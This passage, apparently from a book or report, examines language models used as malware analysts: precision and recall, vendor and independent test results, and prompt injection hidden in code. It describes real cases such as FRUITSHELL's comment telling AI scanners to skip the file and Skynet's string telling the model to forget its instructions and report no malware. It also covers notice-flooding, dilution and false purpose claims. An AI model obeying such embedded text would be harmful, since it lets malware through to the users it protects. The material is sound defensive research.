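However, CWM's training traces of Python functions left out effects outside the program, such as changes to files, which malware analysts most want to record. And if the model simulated the whole toy program, it would have to invent the downloaded text, so every action it reported after that would be based on the invented text instead of what the author wrote.

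## Language models as malware analysts

Predicting that the toy program's total is 499,500 is a different task from deciding whether to delete the program. That decision requires a verdict, which depends on what the program is for as well as what it does. A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may both read and encrypt every document on a disk and contact a server, but the backup tool's user agreed to this and can get the files back. A model could predict every step of both programs correctly and still give them the same label.

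A model can also reach the right verdict despite getting details wrong. For example, it might get the toy program's total wrong but still call the program suspicious for running whatever its author's server sends.

Both mismatches occur in practice. VirusTotal's Code Insight uses Google's Gemini models to describe uploaded files. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports how Code Insight handled a component of Hopper, a legitimate tool for disassembling programs. It correctly said that the component kept a communication channel open and accepted commands, but labelled the component malicious. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (Microsoft, August 2025) describes the opposite case, in which Microsoft's malware-analysis agent, Project Ire, examined a program that shuts down antivirus software. The agent mistook one of the program's functions for a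 defence against debuggers, but correctly judged the program malicious.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between capability and intent. The same function call can start a routine build script or give an attacker control of the machine.

### From a file to a verdict

Other software usually prepares a suspicious file before a language model reads it. Each step of this preparation can lose information or give the file's author some influence over the result.

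The first step is to unpack the file, if necessary, and decompile it. A *decompiler*, such as the free tool Ghidra, translates machine code into something like source code, without the comments and usually without most of the original names. If unpacking fails, the model gets the unpacking routine but not the packed code. The malware's author chooses the packer and the compiler settings, and so has a lot of control over how readable the decompiled code is. Packages written in JavaScript skip this step because programmers distribute them as source code.

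Next, the software extracts *strings* (readable text, such as web addresses), the names of functions the program imports from the operating system, and metadata such as the file's size and digital signature. The model can infer from an imported network function that the program may be able to use the network, but not when or why it does. The program's author chooses the strings and imports, and can include some that the program never uses. A valid signature is harder to fake, though the fake recipe application described earlier had one that looked valid.

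This material may not all fit in the context window, so the software has to select some of it. Quintero and colleagues say that the full decompiled code of an Apple program often exceeds even the largest windows. Code Insight therefore keeps the points where execution starts, the main imports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions. Anything it drops cannot affect the verdict, and the program's author decides how large the program is and where to put the harmful part.

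Selection can also fail by keeping too much text. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, describes a system that limited how many strings it collected from a file but not how long they could be. It produced between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes of evidence for each of 11 malicious files, and none of the six models Choi tested returned a usable answer for any of them.

The operator then asks the model a question. In MARS, the model must choose between benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown, and the prompt includes a warning that one suspicious function does not prove malice. The operator controls this wording, but the model also reads text written by the file's author, which may contain instructions. The model lacks any context the operator leaves out, such as who sent the file and whether the user asked for it. Quintero and colleagues attribute the mistake about Hopper to missing context.

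Finally, the model gives a verdict and an explanation. A one-word label leaves out most of the model's uncertainty, and it may change if the same file is submitted again. Choi submitted the same 30 Windows files to three models ten times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent about whether to raise an alert for only 21 of the files. GLM-5.2, the most consistent model, was consistent for 27.

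Project Ire repeats parts of this process. It maps the possible routes through the program, uses tools to examine one function after another, and adds each finding to a log that Microsoft calls a "chain of evidence". An agent like this can go back to code it skipped, but it still has to choose which functions to examine.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually report two numbers for a malware detector. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious files that the detector flags:

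precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A detector can get perfect recall but poor precision by flagging everything, or perfect precision but almost no recall by flagging only a single obvious virus.

### What vendors report

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two sets of files. The first contained Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public list of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83, and the agent flagged 2% of the benign drivers as malicious.

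The second set was much harder. It had nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for a human specialist. All were newer than the models' training data. Precision was 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26, so the agent missed about three quarters of the malware. It also flagged 4% of the benign files. Microsoft calls this performance moderate, which is fair, although its other tools had failed on all of these files.

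Quintero and colleagues published figures for Code Insight but not its precision or recall. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple programs it had never seen before. Code Insight flagged 164 of them, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Manual review found that 30 of the engines' 67 detections were false positives from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft later corrected. Code Insight also flagged nearly 100 files that every engine had missed. A few were clear malware, but many were in a grey area, such as adware and game cheats. Nobody determined whether the roughly 9,800 files that Code Insight did not flag were malicious, so its recall is unknown.

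An earlier vendor study had much better results. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) tested a system called SocketAI on 5,115 packages from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Three of the five researchers worked for Socket, the company that uses the system. With GPT-4, SocketAI caught 2,089 malicious packages, missed 90 and raised three false alarms, for a precision of over 99% and a recall of about 96%. The researchers favoured small packages to save money, and they say that most of the malicious files were small and the attacks straightforward.

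### What independent tests found

Guo and colleagues reported weaker results for SocketAI in a study that the software engineering conference ASE accepted for October 2026. They rebuilt the system from its published description, using the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, and ran it on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign npm packages. Precision was still 98.2%, but recall was only 44.4%.

The paper gives three reasons why SocketAI missed malware. SocketAI has the model criticise its own first report, and this step often led it to reverse correct detections. The model also scored some real malware below 0.5, the threshold for calling a package malicious. And the system read at most 20 files per package, so it left some of the harmful code unread.

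A second system, IntelGuard, used the same model and had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 93.8%. It finds similar known malware in a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 threat reports and asks the model to compare the new code with it. Guo and colleagues attribute the whole difference in recall to how the two systems present evidence to the model. But the malicious packages in the test came from public collections and security advisories, so the threat reports may describe some of the same attacks, which could explain a small part of the difference.

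GuardDog, a conventional tool with no language model, reached 97.0% precision and 89.9% recall. It took 2.6 seconds per package, and SocketAI took 146. The comparison may favour GuardDog a little, because the experts who confirmed the malicious packages concentrated on code that GuardDog or one other tool had flagged. Still, GuardDog easily beat one of the two language-model systems and came close to the other.

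Choi tested six models on 1,195 compiled Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The models received the strings, imports and metadata from each file, but not decompiled code. The table shows how often they raised an alert, meaning they labeled a file suspicious or malicious.

| Model | Windows malware flagged | Windows benign files flagged | Linux malware flagged | Linux benign files flagged |
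|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% | 85.9% | 0.7% |

These high scores may reflect an easy test. Choi also trained a simple classifier on five facts about each file: its processor type, its size, how random its contents looked, whether it was packed and whether it had a signature. On the Windows files, this classifier averaged 93.6% across the malicious and benign groups, slightly above the language models' average of 92.4%. It had the advantage of training on files from the same collection, in which 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious but only 14% of the 64-bit ones.

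But the language models used more than those five facts. On the 300 files where the simple classifier was least sure, it was right 71% of the time and the language models 84% to 94%. They may have used real signs of harmful behaviour or recognised the names of well-known products and publishers.

A harder test is to find something hidden in an otherwise legitimate program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave agents decompiling tools and asked them to find backdoors (hidden ways into a system) without the source code. In the February results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a success rate of 49%, though Quesma, the company that ran the test, adds that it often flagged safe software. Opus 4.6 has since dropped to second place in the ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*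 The test has only 33 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

### What ordinary obfuscation does

Programmers can buy or download tools that obfuscate code during compilation. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested how four kinds of obfuscation affect language models. One replaces the normal structure of a function with a loop that jumps between numbered pieces. Another adds branches that can never run. A third rewrites simple instructions in more complicated ways, and the fourth cuts blocks of code into smaller ones.

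The paper tested whether models could tell 20 functions with a security flaw from 20 without one. None of the functions were malware, although the paper's title refers to malware detection. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 80% of the functions correctly before obfuscation and 52.5% after, which is close to guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.5% to 57.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 60%.

Obfuscation hurt the models' results almost entirely by causing more false alarms. GPT-4o wrongly reported a flaw in 5 of the 20 secure functions before obfuscation and in 15 after it. Claude Sonnet 4 found more of the real flaws after obfuscation, 18 instead of 14, because it called almost everything flawed. These figures don't support Böke and Torka's claim, in their discussion, that obfuscation makes models miss more flaws. It is more likely that the models treated strange-looking code as dangerous.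 On real files, models that did this would also flag legitimate software whose code is protected.

Choi altered the extracted evidence instead of the code and tested three models on 182 files. Removing the fields that conventional detection rules rely on lowered recall by 10 percentage points. Adding a large amount of unrelated material had no clear effect on recall, but the share of benign files that the models classified as benign fell by 5.5 to 11 points.

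Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages. They think this is because npm does not require a scan before publication, so attackers have little to evade. If more sites started scanning with language models, attackers would have more reason to disguise their code, and recall might fall below today's figures.

### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms are a bigger problem than the precision figures indicate, because about half the files in most of these tests were malicious, and the share is usually much smaller among the files people encounter in ordinary use.

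Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, with a detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 2% of benign files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 alerts, about 4%, are real. At ten minutes per alert, a specialist would need almost 3,500 hours to check them all.

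In general, if *b* is the share of files that are malicious (the *base rate*), *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of benign files flagged, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When malware is rare, precision depends more on the false positive rate *f* than on recall. In the example, cutting *f* from 2% to 0.1% would raise precision from 4% to 47%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 5%.

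The next table applies the formula to some of the systems above. The last column is a calculation that assumes each system's error rates would stay the same on ordinary files.

| System and test | Recall | Benign files flagged | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 file in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocketAI with GPT-4, Zahan and colleagues | 96% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B on Windows files, Choi | 97% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 22% |
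| IntelGuard, Guo and colleagues | 94% | 1.5% | 98% | 6% |
| SocketAI rebuilt, Guo and colleagues | 44% | 0.7% | 98% | 6% |
| Project Ire on drivers, Microsoft | 83% | 2% | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Windows files, Choi | 99% | 18.5% | 84% | 0.5% |

Five of the six had at least 98% precision in their tests, but on ordinary files their precision could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. These estimates are uncertain when the test is small. Qwen3.5-397B raised one false alarm on 297 benign Windows files, so its true false-alarm rate could be above 1%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for triggers, a tester would need about 3,000 benign files with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

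The detector in the first example is still useful for deciding which files to examine first, because a flagged file is about 43 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random, and an unflagged file is about a tenth as likely. But a flag is a poor reason to delete a file automatically.

Precision also improves if the model is given only files that other tools have already found suspicious. Microsoft doesn't give the mix of files in its hard set, but the three published rates imply that a little over half were malicious. For files already flagged as suspicious, 0.89 is therefore the relevant precision. When Zahan and colleagues ran a conventional tool first, the number of files GPT-4 had to read fell from 18,754 to 4,146, and the cost fell from $2,014 to $482. The drawback is that the model can't catch malware that the first tool clears.

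### The case for reading

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to have a model read suspicious files, including speed. In Choi's test, the typical time per file ranged from 2 to 29 seconds depending on the model, and the estimated cost was $3 to $6 per thousand files. The recommended sandbox run takes two minutes, plus the time to reset the machine. Quintero and colleagues say that specialists used to examine fewer than 1% of new files in depth, so without a model, most files would get no expert opinion.

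Reading can also reveal code that a run never reaches, such as the toy program's test for the year 2030, and it doesn't require a machine that suits the program. Code Insight flagged, for example, an add-on for Adobe Lightroom on iPhones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions. It reported that the add-on displayed its own screen over the app and hid much of its text, and suggested that it might steal passwords. A specialist then confirmed that the add-on showed a fake login prompt and sent the passwords to the attacker. To see this in a sandbox, an operator would have needed one of these iPhones, a copy of Lightroom and probably someone to type in a password. More than two weeks later, no antivirus engine had flagged the file.

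Companies that build language models say the models sometimes do better than specialists. Microsoft says its Project Ire agent was the first analyst at the company, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one sample from an advanced attack group. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the agent had contradicted a human expert in several cases and been right, but he did not say how often the expert was right.

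### Is the explanation evidence for the verdict?

A sandbox produces a list of events, and a language model can explain why they matter. The explanation makes the verdict more convincing, but whether the added confidence is justified depends on its content.

Models often describe code accurately. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to summarise harmful code that they had already located, and experts judged 485 of the 500 summaries correct. Of the other 15, eight left out important behaviour, four included behaviour that wasn't in the code, and three described real behaviour wrongly. The setting was favourable because conventional tools had found most of the code and every package was malicious.

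A language model can describe a package's behavior accurately and still misjudge whether it is malicious. In one of Zahan and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 wrote that a package collected sensitive user information and sent it to a remote location, but gave it a malware score of 0.4, below the threshold for an alert. A system that used only the score would have let the malware through, even though the explanation was enough for a person to catch it.

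A model can also invent its explanation. When the older GPT-3.5 examined a file that contained only the words "place holder", it reported that the code was probably gathering system information and sending it to a server. GPT-4 correctly reported that the file contained no code. Zahan and colleagues traced 173 of GPT-3.5's 195 false alarms to made-up findings, mostly about files that were empty or nearly so. SocketAI asked for several reports on each file and had the model review them, but the reports were often identical and repeated the same mistakes, so several matching reports from one model are not much stronger evidence than one.

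Even a true explanation may not be the reason for the verdict. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and Choi points out that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. A model could classify a file as safe because of the publisher's name, then generate a paragraph about its harmless imports. The paragraph might be accurate, but readers would not learn from it that putting the same name on a different file could change that file's verdict.

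An analyst can still use the explanation as a list of claims to check. Code Insight reported that one Apple program downloaded a script from a specific server, saved it under a specific file name, ran it and sent back data from another named file. A specialist confirmed each detail, and these details would be good evidence of malice however the model reached its verdict. Project Ire's report on the antivirus killer similarly names the function that shuts down the security programs, so an analyst can go straight to that code. A statement that a file's behaviour is "consistent with malware" gives the analyst nothing to look up, and it would also fit many backup tools.

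## Text in the code that changes the model's verdict

A language model reads a program's comments along with its code, so a comment can affect the model's verdict even though it has no effect when the program runs. If the comment on the first line of the toy program were deleted or replaced with an unrelated one, every sandbox run would come out the same, but the model's answer might change.

Whoever wrote the untrusted code may be able to influence a model's verdict with a single sentence in the code. To influence a sandbox run, they have to write code that does something, such as checking for a virtual machine, and the sandbox may record the check.

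### How data and instructions get mixed

The operator of a language-model analyser writes a question, such as whether a file is malicious, and software attaches the file or facts extracted from it. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Chat models usually get markers that show where the operator's text ends, and developers train the models to give that text priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A model may therefore fail to keep the operator's question apart from the file and obey any sentence in the file that looks like a command, as Fetterman (2026) describes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*.

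Databases had a similar problem. A website that pasted a visitor's text into a database command could run commands the visitor had typed. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because their instructions and data are both ordinary text.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), a report from a company that hosts and protects websites, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, a chatbot's user tries to override its instructions. In the indirect form, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or source code that a model will process later. Prompt injection in a malware sample is always indirect, because the malware's author never talks to the analyst's model.

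Misleading text can be a *false description*, which makes an untrue statement about the code, as the toy program's comment does. It can also be an *instruction*, which tells the model what to do or answer, such as to report that the file is safe. An author can also use *dilution*, which needs no false statement. The author surrounds the harmful code with so much harmless code that the model overlooks it or never receives it.

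A model that uses a false description as evidence about a file is still doing what the operator asked. Operators can't easily forbid models from using descriptions in the code, because comments and names are often the best evidence of what a programmer meant to do.

### Misleading comments without an attacker

Honest programmers also leave misleading comments, for instance when they change the code and forget to update the comment above it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of text disrupts a model's predictions of what a program outputs. They used 800 questions from CRUXEval, the test of short functions described earlier, and 479 about 85 solutions submitted to a programming practice site. They altered each program in several ways that left its result unchanged, ran the altered versions to make sure, and put the questions to 17 models.

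In one version, comments contradicted the code at points such as loops, conditions and return statements. GPT-4o drafted these comments, and the researchers kept only those that were clearly wrong. A second version put similar messages in print statements, and a third added a plausible but incorrect hint about the result.

When the models answered without written reasoning, the misleading comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, the print statements by 13.3 and the hints by 11.1. The print statement result matters for malware analysis because software can remove every comment from a program without changing what it does, but the text a program prints is part of its behaviour.

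Lam and colleagues also replaced the programs' function and variable names with neutral ones, such as a numbered "Var". Accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the human-written programs but only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where every function already has the uninformative name "f". This shows that the models had been relying on names to work out what the code did, although the change removed helpful names rather than adding misleading ones.

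Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot. The researchers also tested whether telling three of the models to ignore comments helped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the human-written programs.

| Model and way of answering | Original code | Misleading comments | Misleading comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
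| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

The instruction to ignore comments made almost no difference to direct answers. It helped DeepSeek-V3 when the model reasoned step by step, but the model still scored ten points lower than on the original code. An operator who adds a similar line to a malware prompt can't rely on it to stop comments from affecting the verdict.

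The NeurIPS conference version of *CodeCrash* reports an average drop in accuracy of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These figures are larger than the ones above partly because they are relative. For example, a fall from 60% to 48% correct is 12 percentage points but a relative drop of 20%. The averages also cover more than comments. In the paper's earlier version, changes to the code's structure, such as sections that never run, make up half the weight of the matching average.

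Three models trained to reason at length before answering did better still, but the plausible hints caused problems for two of them. On the human-written programs, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting got every answer right on the original code but only 71.6% right with the hints. At its low setting, its accuracy fell only to 79.3%, so additional reasoning made the hints more damaging. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one percentage point on the same programs, though it wrote nearly three times as much reasoning. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out a correct answer, detected that the hint contradicted it, and kept repeating the calculation until it was writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

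The effect also depends on what the models are asked to do. Misleading comments slightly improved their scores when they had to find an input that produced a given output. Lam and colleagues think the comments encouraged the models to ignore parts of the program, which does less harm when many inputs would be correct.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examined the same weakness through names and found that disruptive renaming led models to give more wrong answers with high confidence. The errors came from confusion around the renamed parts, not from failing to follow the program's structure. An analyst who treats a model's confidence as a sign of accuracy would get no warning of such errors.

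A drop in accuracy does not prove that the meaning of misleading text changed a model's answers, because any unusual text might distract the model. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test of whether the answers move in the direction that the misleading names suggest. The difference matters to a malware author, who needs the model to answer "benign", because a distracted model might give any wrong answer, including a false alarm.

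Newer models appear to resist false comments on some security tasks. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) tested comments designed to stop models from reporting vulnerabilities, such as a false claim that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models and 100 pieces of code, the comments had small effects on accuracy, none statistically significant.

This may be because a vulnerability is in the code itself. If a program passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the flaw exists regardless of the comment, and the model can point to the line. A malware verdict depends partly on the program's purpose, which is often unclear from the code, so a comment can influence it more. The result for code review is encouraging, but it does not show that the same models would be unaffected by a false description of malware.

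### Cases from real malware

The earliest known malware with text aimed at an AI analyser is FRUITSHELL, according to Fetterman of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team. FRUITSHELL is a short script from 2025, with variables named after fruits, that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file and claims that the script only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code to do that.

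The comment contains both an instruction and a false description, and a model could reject one and accept the other. It might ignore the advice to skip the file but start its analysis by assuming the program has something to do with prime numbers.

In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different authors or groups. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and some belonged to a much more advanced collection. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a red-team instructor, someone who teaches people to test defences by attacking them. The text then appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. The spread of such a comment is good evidence that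 malware authors expect a model to read their files, but poor evidence that the comment works, because copying it is easy.

Skynet, the unfinished program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, relied only on an instruction for the model to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. Compiling the program would have removed a comment, so the author stored the instruction as a string. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis.

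That test tried only one clumsy text on two models, and Check Point Research was not much reassured by it. The company expects a repeat of what happened with sandboxes. After security companies began running malware in sandboxes, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to evade them, and they may now do the same with AI analysers.

By October 2026, Talos had collected 84 samples that contain instructions meant to influence automated analysis. They date from January 2025 to July 2026 and fall into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. That is very few samples for 19 months, given that VirusTotal can receive almost 10,000 new Apple programs in one day. But the number also depends on how Talos searched. Its tool, CAIRN, searches information about files for traces of AI use, including embedded prompts and text written to fool an AI scanner. It would probably not pick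 out an ordinary false comment that never mentions AI, so the survey doesn't measure how common those are.

Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a high rate for an attack that takes almost no effort, but the summary containing the figure does not give the models, the prompts, the number of runs or what counted as a favourable outcome. A favourable outcome could be a benign verdict, a milder warning or no verdict at all. The figure covers only the best techniques, so a typical attempt presumably did worse.

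The consequences of this figure depend on how the successes were distributed. If each sample fooled the model in a random 35% of runs, an operator who analysed every file three times, and raised an alert if any run found malware, would miss only about 4% of the samples (0.35³). But if 35% of the samples fooled the model every time and the rest never did, the operator would still miss 35%, however many times they repeated the analysis.

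### Cloudflare's experiment

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat research team found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems, in several languages. The script was a Worker, a program that a customer runs on Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare uses language models to check Workers for abuse, and the team decided to measure whether such notices change a model's verdict.

Its first trial used short excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, with false safety notices in a block at the top. Most of the cheaper models became more suspicious. The second trial used full scripts, or as much of each as fit in the model's context window, and scattered the notices at random through the code. The researchers took 100 Workers that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and about a third for relaying internet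 traffic. They made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 notices in five languages, and called the models 18,400 times for verdicts.

Cloudflare does not name the seven models. It calls three of them "frontier", meaning a developer's most capable models, and the other four are faster and cheaper. The table shows the percentage of scripts that each model identified as malicious when the notices were in English.

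| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67 | 67 | 76 |
| Frontier 2 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Frontier 3 | 62 | 67 | 75 |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90 | 67 | 72 |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65 | 75 | 91 |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59 | 65 | 72 |

Twenty notices barely changed the average, which went from 68% to 67%, but non-frontier model 1 lost 23 points and non-frontier model 2 gained 10. At 1,000 notices, the average rose to 75%, and five of the seven models caught more malware than with none. An attacker who does not know which model will read a file therefore cannot know whether adding notices will help.

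The large drop for non-frontier model 1 may mean less than it seems to, because this model may have been calling almost everything malicious. It flagged 90% of the scripts, even though a third of them were larger than the 376 kilobytes it could read at a time (about an eighth of a 3-megabyte file). All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment did not measure how often the models flagged harmless ones. It therefore cannot show whether model 1 was flagging almost everything, or whether the rise at 1,000 notices means that the models got better at telling malware from ordinary software.

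Cloudflare also reports that the models have biases about languages. Non-frontier model 3 flagged clearly more scripts with 1,000 Russian notices (82%) than with English ones (68%). The claim that frontier model 2 is biased against Chinese and Arabic has little support, since that model flagged 69% of scripts with Chinese notices, 67% with Arabic and 68% with English.

The reported number of calls also doesn't match the seven models listed. Seven models, 100 scripts and 23 versions of each script would make 16,100 calls, but the report gives 18,400. That total would fit eight models, as would the 789 valid answers about the unaltered scripts. The report does not explain the difference.

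### The comments or the size of the file?

Cloudflare concludes that the number of notices matters less than the share of the file they take up. The models detected 67.3% of scripts without notices. Detection fell to 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, a range Cloudflare calls the "bypass zone". It was 77.0% when they made up between 1% and 10%, and 98% to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare's explanation is that a few notices influence a model without looking suspicious, while a large number reveal the attack.

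The size of the files is probably a better explanation. Suppose each notice takes up 100 bytes. Twenty notices are then about 4% of a 50-kilobyte script but less than 0.1% of a 3-megabyte one. Adding the same 20 notices to every script therefore puts small scripts and large scripts in different groups. The group below 1% will contain mostly large files, and the models missed most large files even without any notices, as Cloudflare's own figures show:

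| File size | Scripts | Detected with no notices | With 1 notice | With 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Across the same 100 scripts, the overall detection rate is about 67% with no notices, 65% with one and 67% with 20, when each row is weighted by its number of scripts. Nearly all of the 14-point drop to 53.3% disappears in this comparison. If the comments had caused the drop, the rates with one or 20 notices should be well below the rate with none.

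A difference in file sizes alone could produce the 53.3%. Without notices, the models detected about 91% of the scripts up to 3 megabytes and 17.6% of the larger ones, which made up a third of all the scripts. If the larger scripts supplied just over half of the answers in the group below 1%, the average for that group would be 53% even if the notices had no effect. Cloudflare does not give the file sizes within each group, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

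The high detection rate above 25% has a similar explanation. Each notice is 100 bytes, so even 1,000 of them can make up a quarter of a file only if the original script is smaller than about 300 kilobytes. The models already caught 96% of the scripts under 500 kilobytes when there were no notices, so adding notices could raise the rate only slightly.

Notices may still have a small effect on large files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%. But the 1% threshold is not good evidence that attackers do best with a few subtle comments.

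The experiment's most important result is the 12% to 18% detection rate for files over 3 megabytes, and Cloudflare also considers file size its most significant finding. Its researchers found harmful code hidden in large libraries that legitimate developers use. They say models may miss this code because it lies outside the context window or because it is hard to notice among so much ordinary code.

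The experiment can't separate these reasons for the largest files. The largest context window held only 2.8 megabytes, so no model read any file over 3 megabytes in full, and the researchers shortened 47 of the scripts to fit. Models may have missed harmful code because it had been cut from the file. The large scripts may also have differed from the small ones in content, with more traffic relays and fewer obvious phishing pages, for example. A better test of dilution would add increasing amounts of harmless code to the same script while keeping the whole file within the window. Choi did something similar with extracted evidence in the MARS test described earlier, and saw no clear effect on recall.

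Either cause lets the malware escape detection, but the difference matters to an operator because a model that never received the harmful code might find it if the file were sent in several parts.

### Can analysts catch the text?

Fetterman argues that text meant for a model must always be readable, so defenders can always detect it. This is mostly right for instructions. An attacker can encrypt harmful code and decrypt it when the program runs, but a model that only reads the file cannot follow an instruction it cannot read. Ordinary software also has little reason to tell an AI system to skip it, so such an instruction is evidence that the file is malicious. A text search would easily find the nine scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word.

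Malware authors can evade a search for a known instruction by rewording or translating it. Even when a search does find instructions to a model, they may not be hostile. Legitimate programs that use AI also contain prompts and other instructions to models, and Cloudflare warns against mistaking these programs for malware. Because malicious files are rare in ordinary use, even a low rate of such mistakes could produce more false alarms than real detections.

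The argument is much weaker for false descriptions. The toy program's comment is readable, but it looks like the comments in honest programs. To discover that it is false, an analyst has to compare it with what the code does, which is what the model was supposed to find out. The comparison is easy here because the last two lines clearly do more than print a version number. It would be harder if the author had obfuscated those lines, and impossible from the file alone if the comment described the text that the server sends.

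Honest programmers often leave outdated comments, so a comment that contradicts the code does not prove malice. A tool that flagged every mismatch would raise many false alarms about badly maintained software.

Descriptions of a program's purpose are even harder to check, because the code may not contradict them. If a comment in ransomware claims that the program is a backup tool and that the user asked for the encryption, nothing in the code can show that the claim is false. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested one model and found that a plausible false account of a program's purpose changed 30 of 35 malicious verdicts to benign, while a direct command changed none.

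Fetterman recommends building analysers that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Such an analyser would be safe from commands like Skynet's, but a false description of the code could still mislead it, because it would treat the description as evidence. It would also have to distinguish what a file claims about itself from what someone has checked. Cloudflare suggests removing comments before the model reads the code, which eliminates some of these claims but leaves names, printed messages and the details a file gives about its publisher.

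Dilution leaves no suspicious sentence to search for, because the added code can be a genuine copy of a popular library, with accurate comments and sensible names. The file's large size is weak evidence, since many legitimate applications include the same libraries and are just as large.

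## Text in the code that stops the analysis or takes over the analyst's tools

Text aimed at a model can help a malware author even if the model never calls the file benign. The text may stop the model from giving any verdict. If the model is an agent with tools, the text may also lead it to do something the analyst didn't ask for.

### Fake system errors

On 22 May 2026, someone uploaded a Mac program to VirusTotal that lets a remote operator control the computer and can steal browser data and stored passwords. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, links the program with high confidence to malware aligned with North Korea.

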